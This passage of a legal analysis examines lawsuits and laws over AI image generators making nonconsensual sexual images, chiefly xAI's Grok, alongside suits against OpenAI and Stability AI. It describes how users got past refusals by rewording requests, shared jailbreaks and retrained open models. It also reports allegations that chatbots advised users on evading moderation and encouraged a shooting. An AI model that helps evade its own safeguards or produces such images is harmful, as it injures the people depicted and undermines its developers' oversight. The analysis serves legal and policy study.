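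The reasoning in *Elmore* fits Doe well, because she could not insist that a stranger use an image generator with better safeguards. She has an X account, so a court might hold her to X's terms on where to sue, but that would not mean she had chosen to let Grok alter her photograph. Roe is even more clearly a bystander, because she is not alleged to have used X. Her father's images did not appear on X, so her claim cannot rely on Grok's practice of posting pictures publicly, which strengthens Doe's claim.

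The kind of injury is a bigger problem, because strict product liability has mainly covered physical injury and property damage. A court could accept that Doe suffered severe distress and still decide that strict liability doesn't cover it.

Negligence gives her a better chance. In *Molien v. Kaiser Foundation Hospitals* (1980), a doctor wrongly diagnosed a woman with syphilis and told her to inform her husband, who then sued over his own distress. The California Supreme Court allowed his claim without a physical injury, because the doctor should have foreseen the effect on him. Later decisions established that Californians have no general duty to avoid upsetting other people. A plaintiff with no physical injury usually has to show that the defendant owed them a more specific duty, based for example on a relationship between them or a task the defendant took on.

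Doe bases that duty on Grok's alteration of people's photographs. This seems a sensible limit, because xAI would owe the duty only to the person in a harmful picture and not to the thousands of viewers it might upset. A court might object that Grok alters millions of photographs, so the number of possible claimants would still be very large. But xAI's system handles each photograph, so the company has an opportunity to check it that a camera maker doesn't have.

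The teenagers have stronger evidence of harm. According to Lieff Cabraser, one has recurring nightmares and needed special arrangements at school, and another cannot sleep without medical help. They can also expect a notice every time investigators find their images in a criminal case, for the rest of their lives. These facts would help them prove serious distress, and medical evidence might bring their claims closer to an ordinary personal injury case.

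Some of the claims avoid the problem. A California statute on the commercial use of a person's likeness provides at least $750 even if the actual loss is smaller, which would come to $75 million for a class of 100,000 people. But Doe would have to prove that xAI knowingly used her likeness to advertise or sell Grok, which is different from proving that it designed Grok badly.

### Would a stricter prompt have been enough?

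A stricter system prompt is an attractive alternative design because xAI could have written one with very little effort. The company already had a list of activities Grok should refuse to help with. It could have added a sentence forbidding Grok to sexualise photographs of real people, and tested the result before release. If the sentence reduced the number of harmful pictures, it would have "reduced or avoided" the risk, as the *Restatement (Third)* requires. But Doe must also prove that the safer design would probably have prevented her own injury.

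Suppose, using invented figures, that 2% of requests to an image generator produce harmful images. A stricter system prompt would cut that rate to 1.2%. Adding a request filter and an output classifier to the stricter prompt would cut it to 0.2%.

| Design | Harmful images a day | Images avoided | Chance of avoiding a given image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing design | 20,000 | None | None |
| Stricter prompt | 12,000 | 8,000 | 40% |
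| Stricter prompt and filters | 2,000 | 18,000 | 90% |

A claimant must prove that her case is more likely than not, which means a probability above 50%. On these figures alone, someone whose picture came from the existing design cannot prove that a stricter prompt would have prevented it, because the chance is 40%, but she can prove that the whole package would have. The developer might therefore be careless for omitting a sentence that would have cost almost nothing to add and would have prevented 8,000 harmful images a day, yet owe nothing to any of the people pictured.

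That result assumes that every harmful image was equally easy to prevent. A model is more likely to refuse a blunt request to undress someone than one that disguises its purpose. If the user's request was blunt, Doe could argue that the chance of preventing her image was well above 40%. She should therefore ask xAI for its statistics and the exact wording of the request that produced her image.

A court order to change the prompt would not raise the same difficulty, because the judge would not have to work out which past images the change would have prevented. Doe asks for an order to stop Grok from making such pictures.

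The package also has to be worth its cost. If it costs $2,980 a day to run, preventing each of the 18,000 images avoided costs about 17 cents. Under Hand's formula, leaving it out is careless if the average harmful image does more than 17 cents of damage, which is a very low threshold.

Filters also block some lawful requests. If the package blocks 300,000 of them a day, each worth 10 cents to the user, that adds $30,000, for a total daily cost of $32,980, or about $1.83 for each harmful image avoided. Blocked lawful requests account for more than 90% of that total. A developer defending its lack of filters would therefore do better to study how many lawful requests they would block than to object to the cost of computing.

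Even $1.83 is not much. Five hours of work, about what Doe says she missed, would pay $36.25 at the federal minimum wage. If one harmful picture in nineteen cost someone that much in lost pay and the others did no harm, the average loss per picture would be $1.91, which is more than $1.83, so the package would still be worthwhile.

A defence lawyer would object that this comparison overstates the filters' benefit, because the prompt alone would have prevented 8,000 of the images and the filters only the other 10,000. If the filters account for all of the package's costs, the threshold rises to about 30 cents without counting the blocked requests and $3.30 counting them. This calculation is fairer for deciding whether a developer that already has a strict prompt must add filters. But xAI had no such prompt, so Doe can reasonably compare its conduct with the whole package.

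The figures also leave out some costs and benefits. A filter that blocked nearly a third of lawful requests would drive many customers away, and a developer would presumably improve it. If it wrongly blocked 30,000 requests instead of 300,000, the threshold for the whole package would fall to about 33 cents. Distress is much harder to price than lost wages, but a jury could conclude that the harm of humiliation exceeds a few dollars without giving it a precise value.

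### Attitude and cause

xAI's best reply may be that the prompt shows its attitude to sexual content but did not cause the pictures. On this view, the missing filters did the causal work, and the claimants quote the prompt because it makes the company look bad.

The claimants' own complaints support this reply, given Doe's omission and the teenagers' doubts about prompts. The teenagers cite xAI's "good intent" wording as a reason the company should have known of the danger. Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says* reported on another proposed class action, filed in August, which alleges that xAI trained Grok on abusive images that Grok had produced. If that is true, rewriting the prompt would not have removed what the model had learned.

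The connection is especially weak for the three original teenagers. xAI published the prompt wording they quote on November 6, 2025, and one of them learned of the images on December 6, so some of the images may be older than the prompt. The man who made the images allegedly used another company's app, which may have had different instructions. To show that xAI licensed its image tools to such apps, the teenagers cite a service xAI announced on January 28, 2026, after his arrest, so they will need evidence of an earlier arrangement. The two girls who joined later have a more direct claim against xAI because their abusers allegedly used Grok itself.

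On present evidence, xAI's reply seems largely right about causation. A filter that rejects a finished picture works even if the model ignores its instructions, and nobody has published a test of how a stricter prompt would have changed Grok's images. The prompt could still have been a cause in Doe's case if a clear ban would have stopped Grok's text model from passing the request to the image tool.

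But the reply does little to free xAI from liability, because the company controlled both the filters and the prompt and cannot avoid liability by blaming one of its own omissions instead of the other. The prompt would still be useful evidence that xAI had considered adult sexual content and chosen to allow it. That could help Doe prove that the harm was foreseeable, and might support punitive damages if she also showed that xAI knew strangers would become victims and disregarded the danger.

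The distinction between attitude and cause could matter more to a business that rents a model and writes its own system prompt. If the prompt were the only safeguard the business could change, a 40% chance that changing it would have prevented the picture would give the business a good defence against an individual claim. The claimant would then have to show that the business could have added a filter or should have rented a safer model.

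## Blaming the user: crimes, jailbreaks and modified models, 2026

xAI's other defence is to blame the person who typed the request. In January 2026 Musk posted that Grok makes images "only according to user requests", a remark that HODL FM reproduced. That is true, but it was equally true of Grok's competitors, which refused many such requests.

Blaming the user is a stronger defence the further the developer is from the harm. xAI ran the model that altered Jane Doe's photograph. OpenAI ran the chatbot that a gunman allegedly used before a shooting at Florida State University, but the gunman fired the shots. Stability AI, which the Tennessee teenagers added to their suit in July, publishes models for others to run and change.

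### xAI sues its users

On July 14, 2026, xAI sued Terry Harwood, a 67-year-old from South Carolina, in a federal court in Texas. Police had arrested him in February on charges of sexually exploiting minors, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI sues Grok user over sexualized 'deepfakes'* (2026). xAI alleges that he turned ordinary photographs of adults and children into explicit images. According to the complaint, as described in Moon's *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes* (2026), he did this through two accounts between December 8 and February 18.

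xAI does not deny that Grok made the images. It says that Grok at first "refused to follow the prompts" and that Harwood "repeatedly submitted further prompts, with alterations", in passages quoted by The Next Web's *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*. Engineers call a request worded to get past a model's safeguards a jailbreak. The complaint also describes Grok as a "neutral tool, subject to user control", according to Tech Brew's *xAI sues a man for misusing Grok*, which is close to the language courts have used to protect platforms under Section 230.

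xAI wants damages, a permanent ban and a declaration that Harwood broke its terms of service. It also wants him to cover what his victims' lawsuits cost it, under an indemnity clause in those terms (Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026)). In August xAI sued another user, an Arkansas photographer, accusing him of making sexual images from photos he had taken of children for clients (gen-ai.news' *xAI Sues Photographer, Blaming Him for Sexual Images Created With Grok* (2026)). xAI sued at least three people under its terms of service that year, including Ashley St. Clair in January, but its dispute with her is over where she may sue, not over anything she made.

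The indemnity clause does not affect the victims' rights, because they did not agree to Harwood's contract. It is also odd for xAI to rely on the clause while denying responsibility, since xAI would mostly need it if it had to pay a victim. Few individuals could cover much of a class-action judgment anyway.

Blaming the user could save xAI much more money when a jury divides up the damages. Under a rule that California voters approved in 1986, each defendant in an injury case pays for distress and other non-economic harm only in proportion to its share of the fault. In *Weidenfeller v. Star & Garter* (1991), a man attacked in a bar's car park sued the bar over poor lighting and security. The jury assigned 75% of the fault to the attacker and 20% to the bar, and the appeal court limited the bar's liability to 20% of the non-economic damages. Doe's loss is nearly all distress, so if the rule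 covers her claim, xAI could lose the argument about superseding cause and still pay only a fraction of the total.

### What the pleadings give away

The complaint against Harwood somewhat helps xAI's own defence. If the logs support the complaint, they show that Grok had a safeguard and that at least one user had to work to get past it, which would bring xAI's position closer to Johnson & Johnson's in the Tylenol case.

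But the evasion xAI describes was not very sophisticated. By its own account, a man kept rewording his requests until some of them worked, and a developer should expect that of anyone who badly wants a forbidden picture. Persistence also makes a low failure rate less reassuring. OpenAI's image system let through 0.52% of the sexual requests in its tests. If each attempt had that chance independently, one request would succeed about once in 190 tries, but a user who made 200 would have a probability of

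1 − 0.9948²⁰⁰ ≈ 65%

of getting at least one forbidden image. If the developer locked the account after five failed attempts, the probability would fall to under 3%. The user could open more accounts, but he would need 40 of them to make 200 attempts. Real users learn from each refusal, so they would probably do better than this calculation suggests. A lock would also catch some innocent people, such as a parent editing beach photographs, so someone would have to review appeals. Even so, it looks cheap, and xAI evidently had the records of refusals it would need.

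One of the claimants who joined the teenagers' suit in July describes conduct that is harder to call evasion. Her stepfather allegedly used Grok to make about 7,000 explicit images and videos from a single photograph of her at about age 11, according to Michigan Public's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (2026). Her lawyer says the police told her that he chose Grok because it was more responsive than other models. xAI allegedly sent the authorities one report about her, in February. If these allegations are right, counting how often each user submitted the same photograph would have identified him thousands of images earlier.

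xAI also concedes a good deal about what it expected. It tells the Texas court that "not all users have good intentions", and that in 2026 it had suspended 52,222 accounts and made 73,604 reports to the national clearinghouse for missing and exploited children. That is about 380 reports a day. The totals are creditable as enforcement, but they make it very difficult to say that this misuse was unforeseeable by the summer. They are less useful to Doe, whose picture dates from the third day of the year.

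The terms of service may help Doe more. xAI says its terms and usage policy forbid "undressing or nudifying real persons". If that wording was already in force when Harwood allegedly started in December, xAI had identified what happened to Doe as a misuse and told users not to do it, while the published Grok 4.1 prompt contained no matching instruction to Grok. Giving the rule only to users is a weak safeguard because they are the people likely to break it. Doe's lawyers can quote xAI's statements from the Harwood case because the hearsay rule does not exclude an opposing party's own statements, though xAI could still explain or contradict them.

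Musk threatened in a post that people who make illegal content with Grok will face the same consequences "as if they upload illegal content". Maruf, in *Elon Musk’s xAI sues user over allegedly creating child sexual abuse materials*, notes that xAI quotes the post in its complaint. The comparison has a similar weakness, because someone who uploads an illegal picture already has it, whereas Harwood allegedly had ordinary photographs and Grok made the illegal part.

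xAI repeated its argument in November, after Oregon and Virginia sued. Silverman (2026), in *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*, quotes its statement that people who tried to make such images were "working aggressively to circumvent our safeguards". That might describe Harwood. It does not describe a stranger who tagged Grok under a woman's photograph in January and asked for a bikini. When NPR's reporters tried the words "put her in a bikini" in July, Google's and OpenAI's chatbots refused and the free version of Grok showed a loading error. Users should not have to attempt anything cleverer than that before a safeguard responds.

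### The shooting at Florida State University

On April 17, 2025, a gunman killed two people on Florida State University's campus in Tallahassee. One victim's widow sued OpenAI in federal court, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the shooting and helped the gunman plan it. Sutton (2026), in *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*, reports that a survivor, Reese Gourley, filed a second federal suit in August 2026 against OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies.

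OpenAI asked the court in September to dismiss the widow's case. It argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The widow responded in October, and the court appears not to have ruled by early December.

OpenAI has the stronger argument on the duty to warn. American law does not generally require people to report that someone else may commit a crime. The best-known exception is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), in which a patient told a university therapist that he intended to kill a young woman, and later did. The California Supreme Court held that a therapist in that position must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. In *Boynton v. Burglass* (1991), a Florida appeals court declined to follow *Tarasoff* in a case about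 a psychiatrist's outpatient, although the state has since legislated on reporting threats. A court reluctant to impose this duty on a psychiatrist who knew the patient is unlikely to impose it on a chatbot company with hundreds of millions of users. Courts also have good reason to be cautious, because a company that feared liability for every missed threat would report many people who were writing fiction or venting.

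But the widow does not need a duty to warn if she can prove that ChatGPT's own answers contributed to the attack. That claim is about how OpenAI designed its product, so not knowing about the gunman's plan is no defense. The Florida test that Judge Conway applied to Character.AI concerns general risks, so it is enough for foreseeability that OpenAI could foresee some users seeking help with violence, even if it could not foresee this gunman. OpenAI would have difficulty denying that it had considered that risk.

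Her difficulty will be proving causation, and it differs between her two allegations. The alleged help with planning may consist of answers that would be harmless if given to almost anyone else. A delivery driver might also want to know when a building is busiest, and refusing everyone who asks would withhold many useful answers for little gain in safety. But no legitimate user loses anything if a chatbot never encourages a mass shooting, so if the transcripts contain such encouragement, the risk-utility test strongly favours her. She would still have to show that the encouragement made a difference to someone who may already have decided to attack.

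In a set of suits over another shooting, OpenAI cannot so easily say that it knew nothing. On February 10, 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. OpenAI had banned her account in June 2025 after she repeatedly described gun violence, and its staff had discussed telling the police but decided against it, as the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026) recounts from earlier reporting. In a motion to dismiss that became public on December 7, OpenAI says it does not have a psychotherapist's "special duty to warn".

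The company adds that ChatGPT refused her requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). This is decent evidence that the safeguards usually worked, but it also means that OpenAI's systems had refused one person more than 1,800 times. She evidently regained access after the ban, because OpenAI quotes her complaining about updates from that autumn. OpenAI's stronger argument may be that her use of ChatGPT fell by more than 90% after that complaint, which would weaken the link between the chatbot and what she did in February.

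IT之家 also relays a report that ChatGPT had advised Van Rootselaar on avoiding OpenAI's moderation. Oregon and Virginia make a similar allegation about Grok, according to The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026). Either allegation would be very damaging if proved, because a developer cannot plausibly blame a user for following its own model's instructions for evasion.

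### Stability AI and the model that others can change

Stability AI makes Stable Diffusion, a family of image generators. Anyone can download their weights, the numbers a model learns in training. In March, the Tennessee teenagers said the app used to make their images ran on xAI's model. They now allege that it "relied on Stability AI's image-producing tools". An app can use more than one model, but if this one used only Stability's, the three original claimants would have little basis for their claims against xAI. Their lawyers at Lieff Cabraser propose separate classes, one for images made with Grok and one for images made through apps built on Stability's models.

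A company that publishes a model gives up most of the safeguards available to xAI. Stability generally cannot see what people ask its downloaded models to draw, so it cannot refuse a request, check the picture or close an account. Whoever runs the model can leave out a filter that came with it, and further training can undo restrictions built into the model. Stability also can't recall copies. Before release, it does control what the model learns, and it decides how thoroughly to test the model, what the licence allows and whether to publish the weights.

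The teenagers focus on the training data, alleging that Stability trained early versions on a dataset known to contain child abuse images. For version 2, released in 2022, the company filtered explicit material out of the data. Some users complained of "censorship", and the version was much less popular than those before and after it. The teenagers say Stability then removed the restrictions to win users back. The company told NPR that it has "robust safeguards" and that any suggestion that safety is not a top priority is "categorically wrong".

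Version 2 is unusually good evidence of a reasonable alternative design, because Stability had already built and released it. Doe, by contrast, has to argue from what xAI's competitors did. But version 2's unpopularity is also evidence of the safer design's drawbacks. If people left because they could no longer make explicit pictures of real people without those people's consent, a court should give that loss no weight. If the filter made the model worse at drawing people in general, the loss was real. Researchers at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, MIT and elsewhere found that a more recent version produced a higher proportion of explicit content than version 2 did. That fits the teenagers' theory, though people who wanted explicit content may have picked the more permissive version.

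Stability's obvious defence is that somebody else altered the product. New York's highest court accepted this defence in the case of the moulding machine whose safety gate an employer had cut. That case is comparable if the app's maker retrained the model to produce explicit images it previously could not make. The comparison fails if the app ran the model as Stability released it, because nobody else would have altered it, and the teenagers allege that Stability itself removed the safeguard. The rule on component suppliers would similarly protect Stability if it had merely supplied a sound part.

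So the teenagers need to find out which version the app used and what its maker changed. Stability may not know, and the app's maker has good reason not to help. Causation is also a problem. Filtering the later versions would not necessarily have stopped the app, because anyone who had downloaded an early version could go on using it. The teenagers' allegation about the data behind the early versions partly answers this, but only if they can trace the app to one of those versions or show that it would have worked less well without the newer model.

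### Which misuse a developer should foresee

Since almost any misuse of a popular AI system is foreseeable in a general sense, courts will need a narrower test for which misuse a developer must design against. The older product cases and these suits suggest five factors: how much effort the misuse takes, whether people had reported it, how the developer marketed the system, how often the misuse happens and how cheaply the developer could prevent it.

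Developers emphasise the effort needed to jailbreak a model, but this factor can mislead. Finding a jailbreak may take skill and patience, but copying one from a public forum takes neither. A court should therefore consider how much effort the jailbreak took for the person who caused the harm, not for the person who discovered the method.

Reports help prove notice only if they came before the harm and concerned the same product. According to Oregon's complaint, xAI and X together sent the national clearinghouse 220,234 reports in January 2026, up from 116,850 in December. The increase is weaker evidence of notice than it looks, because xAI's own count for the year to mid-July was only 73,604, so X must have sent at least about two-thirds of the January reports. Some of those may have concerned pictures that Grok posted, but others were presumably about ordinary uploads.

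Marketing is persuasive evidence that misuse was foreseeable when it promotes the misuse itself. "Spicy" mode makes requests for sexual images entirely predictable, though not necessarily requests for images of real people. Virginia also relies on xAI's promotion of Grok's "rebellious streak", which seems weak evidence because a chatbot can be rude without generating images that undress people.

| | One-line request to undress a stranger | Widely shared jailbreak | Model retrained by another company |
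|---|---|---|---|
| Effort | A few ordinary words | Copying someone else's wording | Data, computing power and some skill, but none for the app's customers |
| Reports | Complaints reach the developer directly | The method is public | The developer may never hear of the app |
| Marketing | Relevant if the developer promotes sexual images | Relevant if it promotes weak restrictions | Relevant if it promotes removing restrictions |
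| Frequency | The developer can count requests | The developer can search for the wording | The developer usually sees nothing |
| Cheapest precaution | A refusal or a filter | Blocking the method once it is known | Filtering the training data before release |

The one-line request is an easy case because an ordinary person would use the product that way, the developer can see the request, and competitors refuse it. xAI could still contest causation or the kind of injury Doe suffered, but it would have a very weak argument that her picture resulted from unforeseeable misuse.

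For the shared jailbreak, the date of the harm matters most. If a new method appears on a Monday and the developer could reasonably block it by Wednesday, someone harmed on Tuesday has a weak claim, unless the developer had skipped tests that would have found the method earlier. Someone harmed by the same method a month later has a strong claim. Developers therefore have an incentive to watch the places where people trade jailbreaks and to act on what they find. Requiring them to block every variation would be unfair, but relying on refusals alone is hard to defend, because an output classifier can catch the finished picture however the user worded the request.

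Retraining is also foreseeable, since allowing it is one reason to publish a model's weights. But the law should hold the original developer only to the precautions it could take before release. If the developer removed explicit images from its data, tested the result and published a model that could not readily make such images, a firm that later spent money retraining it to make them should bear the liability. If the model could already make them at release, the retraining explains much less of the harm.

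## State laws, state lawsuits and the free-speech defence, 2026

Much AI-generated sexual content is lawful, and a developer does not need to blame the user for lawful output. The free-speech group FIRE points out that the First Amendment generally protects sexual content involving adults, including when it is made with AI. So xAI's instruction that Grok place no restrictions on adult sexual content cannot by itself be the wrong that Jane Doe is suing over.

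### Permission, age checks and consent

A developer's policy on sexual content involves at least three decisions: whether to allow adult content at all, whether to check users' ages before supplying it, and whether to allow sexual pictures of real people without their consent.

Developers disagree most about allowing adult content. Anthropic's usage policy, revised in September 2025, bans sexually explicit material. Google's, revised in December 2024, bans content made for pornography or sexual gratification but allows exceptions for educational, scientific and artistic purposes. xAI had already introduced "Spicy Mode" when Sam Altman announced in October 2025 that OpenAI would allow erotica for verified adults from that December. OpenAI later postponed the launch. These are commercial and ethical choices. If a jury punished xAI merely for making the most permissive one, it would be punishing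 the company for legal speech.

Age checks matter to people like Megan Garcia, whose son was 14 when he started using Character.AI. But an age check on Grok would not have protected Doe, because any adult could have passed it and asked for the same picture.

The companies' written rules on sexual pictures of real people hardly differ. Google forbids intimate images made without consent, and xAI's terms forbid "undressing or nudifying real persons". If xAI had that rule in January, it agreed that nobody should make a picture like Doe's, and the dispute is over whether it designed Grok to follow that rule, not over what people should be free to make.

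### Is a content policy protected speech?

A developer can raise a free-speech defence against a negligence claim as well as against a statute. The First Amendment restricts governments, and Doe is a private person suing a company. But the Supreme Court held in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), a defamation case about a newspaper advertisement, that a court awarding damages under state law exercises the state's power.

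The best authority for the free-speech defence is *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which Justice Barrett expressed the doubts about AI moderation that Judge Conway later relied on. Florida and Texas had limited large platforms' freedom to remove or demote posts. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that a platform makes expressive choices when it compiles a feed under its own content rules, much as a newspaper editor does. A state may not override those choices to get what it considers a better balance of views. xAI could argue that it makes the same kind of choice when it tells Grok to allow adult content, except that it does so before the picture is created rather than after.

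That argument works well for erotica but is weak for pictures of people who did not consent. Florida and Texas wanted to change which opinions the platforms carried, whereas a consent requirement applies regardless of the idea a picture conveys. Kagan also left open whether a feed that responds only to users' behaviour is expressive, and Grok was responding to a user's request. xAI can hardly claim that it made an editorial decision to publish pictures its own terms forbid.

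Claimants may go too far, though, if they reply that a consent rule regulates only conduct, because a court has to look at what a picture shows to tell whether it is sexual. In *State v. Casillas* (2020), the Minnesota Supreme Court found that a law against sharing private sexual images without consent restricted protected speech. It still upheld the law under strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling purpose and the least restrictive means of achieving it. One reason was that the law applied only to people who knew, or should have known, that the person pictured did not consent. Doe would probably do better to argue that a duty to respect consent is narrow enough to survive strict scrutiny than to argue that it does not restrict speech.

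The Supreme Court gave age checks firmer support in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), when it upheld a Texas law that makes websites verify users' ages if more than a third of their material is sexual and harmful to minors. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for six of the nine justices, applied intermediate scrutiny, which requires a law to serve an important purpose without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. He considered the burden on adults incidental because they could still see the material after proving their age.

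After that ruling, a developer would struggle to argue that age checks for sexual chatbots are unconstitutional, but it could still object to a jury imposing them. The Texas legislature told websites in advance what to do, whereas a negligence verdict comes after the harm and may not specify which check would have been enough. Because the ruling concerned sexual material, it is also of little help to families whose children talked to a chatbot about suicide.

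A developer that claims the output as its own speech risks losing the protection of Section 230, which covers only information that someone else provided. *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024) concerned a ten-year-old girl who died after TikTok recommended a video of a "blackout challenge". The federal appeals court in Philadelphia reasoned from *Moody* that the recommendations were TikTok's own speech, so Section 230 did not protect them. If xAI argues in one court that Grok's pictures express xAI's editorial judgment, Doe can quote that argument when xAI claims in another court that the user made them.

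### Minnesota bans the tool

In February 2026, three women told a Minnesota House committee that a man they had trusted had used AI to make sexual images of them. Jessica Guistolise said he had taken a family photograph from her private Facebook account and made such images of more than 80 other women. Megan Hurley missed two months of work and went into debt while trying to recover and find the other women. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office recounts their testimony in its *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026).

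Minnesota's legislature responded by banning AI nudification technology by 197 votes to 1, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026). Texas and California had already passed laws aimed at operators of these tools, but MultiState's *Minnesota Bans Nudification Technology in First-of-Its-Kind Law* describes Minnesota as the first state to ban the tools outright.

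The Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606* bars anyone who controls a website, app or other service from letting users "nudify" a picture with it, or from doing so on their behalf. Nudifying means making a picture of an identifiable person that shows an intimate part the original did not show, realistically enough that a reasonable person would believe it belonged to that person. The ban exempts tools that require substantial skill and judgment from a human creator. The person pictured can sue for up to three times their actual damages, including mental anguish, plus punitive damages and legal fees. The state can seek up to $500,000 for each unlawful use, and the money goes to services for crime victims. According to *Nudification technology*, Davis and Pampuch's (2026) summary for the Minnesota House, the law does not change Section 230.

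A Minnesotan in Doe's position would have a much easier case under this law than Doe has in California. She would mainly have to show that Grok made the picture and that it met the law's definition. She would not have to prove that Grok is a product, that its design was defective or that a different system prompt would have prevented the harm. She would also avoid the argument that product liability does not cover distress. Doe cannot use the law because it applies only to claims that arose on or after August 1.

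The law makes no exception for a company that took reasonable care. If requests to undress real people succeeded at the 0.52% rate that OpenAI measured for sexual requests, 1,000 requests would produce about five violations and up to $2.5 million in penalties. In a negligence case, OpenAI could cite its efforts to block the other 995 as a defence.

### xAI's challenge and Minnesota's reply

xAI sued Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison, on July 27. It objected that the law applies even when the person pictured agreed to the image or created it, according to the Free Speech Center, and that its definition of an intimate part covers areas people routinely show in public. Jeff Kosseff, a law professor who specialises in the First Amendment, gave the inner thigh as an example in MPR News' *First Amendment questions at center of lawsuit against Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026). He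 thought xAI had strong arguments, the most important of which was probably the one about consent.

Minnesota argues that the law regulates what a tool can do, not what anyone says. It relies partly on xAI's own description of Grok Imagine as a "tool" whose users create the images. xAI uses similar language to blame users such as Terry Harwood, whom it is suing in Texas. Attributing the images to users makes it harder for xAI to claim them as its own expression.

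xAI could rely on its users' free-speech rights instead, as Character.AI did with some success. Minnesota replies that xAI cannot speak for people it bans and sues for making these very pictures. That is a clever point and may well be right about Harwood. It is less persuasive for someone who wants to edit her own photograph, though xAI's terms, as quoted, forbid that too. A company may also adopt a stricter rule than the state could impose on it, and xAI's own rule does not carry a $500,000 penalty every time a filter fails.

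Minnesota defends the law's lack of a consent exception by arguing that an adult who wants a nude picture of herself can take one. It compares the law to a federal ban on breaking the encryption on DVDs. When challengers to that ban raised the hypothetical case of a teacher who wanted to show part of a film in class, the court answered that the teacher could use an ordinary DVD player. But the comparison helps Minnesota only if a consent exception would make its law hard to enforce. The state's better argument is that a company cannot reliably verify consent, since a user can lie about whose photograph it is. The legislature could have dealt with that by requiring companies to check, so the lack of an exception seems to be the weakest part of the law.

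Minnesota's position on satire is also weak. The state maintains that parody is exempt because the law covers only pictures realistic enough to fool a reasonable person. But a realistic picture of a politician as a shirtless strongman might be obvious satire because of its caption, and viewers could still think the chest was his. Minnesota adds that people can make such pictures with Photoshop, but the law still denies satirists the easiest way to make them.

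The dispute over swimwear matters more for cases like Doe's. Minnesota says its law would not apply to a photograph of a competitive swimmer in a Speedo, but would apply if AI put a fully clothed man into one. It sees the injury as showing a part of the body the person had chosen not to show in that picture. On that reading, the law would probably cover a bikini picture like Doe's. This sensibly explains why such pictures hurt people, but combined with a definition that includes the inner thigh, it could also make a company liable for putting a man into running shorts.

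Kosseff called the law "basically strict liability", because it applies whether or not a company knew about a picture or tried to prevent it. The Supreme Court rejected that approach for bookshops in *Smith v. California* (1959). Los Angeles had punished a bookseller for having an obscene book in his shop without requiring proof that he knew what was in it. The justices feared that booksellers would stock only what they had read, which would keep legal books from the public. xAI can make the same argument about an image tool, and it told the court in its own case that it would suspend features in Minnesota to avoid fines. But xAI's computers make each picture and can inspect it before anyone sees it, while a bookseller cannot read everything in the shop.

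*Moody* also makes xAI's case harder in one respect. xAI is asking a court to strike down the whole law, so it must show that the law's unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh its legitimate ones. The Supreme Court sent the Florida and Texas cases back because the lower courts had not made that comparison. Minnesota points out that xAI gave figures for its reports of child abuse material in 2026 and for arrests (244), but none for the lawful pictures the ban would prevent.

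However, Minnesota overstates how much of what the law covers is beyond dispute. It says the Constitution gives no protection to AI-generated pornography of children, and cites a 1982 decision about real children. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court protected some computer-generated images that involved no real child. But in 2014 the federal appeals court that covers Minnesota upheld a man's conviction over a picture that put a real child's face on an adult having sex, though it applied strict scrutiny.

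### What the courts have decided so far

The Justice Department filed a statement on August 18, a day before the hearing. According to The Next Web, the department argued that Minnesota's law reaches further than federal law but took no position on whether the judge should block it. Gizmodo reported that the department also warned about a patchwork of state rules. In April the department had joined xAI's challenge to a Colorado AI law (Axios, *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law*, 2026).

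The department is right that Minnesota went further than federal law. The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 punishes people who publish intimate images without consent, including AI fakes, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. It does not penalise companies for offering tools that make such images. Minnesota compares that approach to putting out buckets instead of stopping the leak. The federal act also defines intimate images more narrowly, so it would probably not cover a fake image of someone in a bikini.

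On September 4, Judge Donovan Frank refused to block the law. He found that xAI had waited too long, suing nearly three months after the governor signed the bill and days before it took effect. He also found no showing of irreparable harm, meaning harm that a later judgment could not put right. Law360 quoted his view that the balance of equities "weighs heavily in favor of the state". He called the constitutional issues "complex" and left them for later, according to MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026). AI Challenge Watch's case tracker *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* notes that he did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win, so his ruling is not a precedent for treating an image generator as conduct.

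xAI appealed the same day. On October 2 the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Minnesota and six neighbouring or nearby states, put the law on hold during the appeal, as MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) reported. Its order was a single sentence without reasons (Bot Mutiny, citing CBS Minnesota). The judges may have doubted that the law is constitutional, since courts usually consider the likely outcome before granting such an order. They may also simply have disagreed with Frank about delay and harm.

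In *Musk's Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI's First Amendment*, Kosseff (2026) thinks the appeal may settle what state of mind an AI company must have to be liable. A decision would bind the judges hearing two Arkansas families' claims against xAI, but not the California judge in Doe's case. The families sued in July over sexual images that users allegedly made of their daughters with Grok.

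The Eighth Circuit's reasoning will matter more than the result. If it strikes the law down because the law has no exception for consent and does not require fault, negligence claims like Doe's would be largely unaffected, since she says she did not consent and must prove carelessness anyway. Her strict liability claim would be more vulnerable because it does not require fault. If the court holds that Grok's pictures are xAI's own protected speech, developers would have a defence against almost every design claim based on output. If it accepts that the law regulates a tool, claimants everywhere would cite the ruling.

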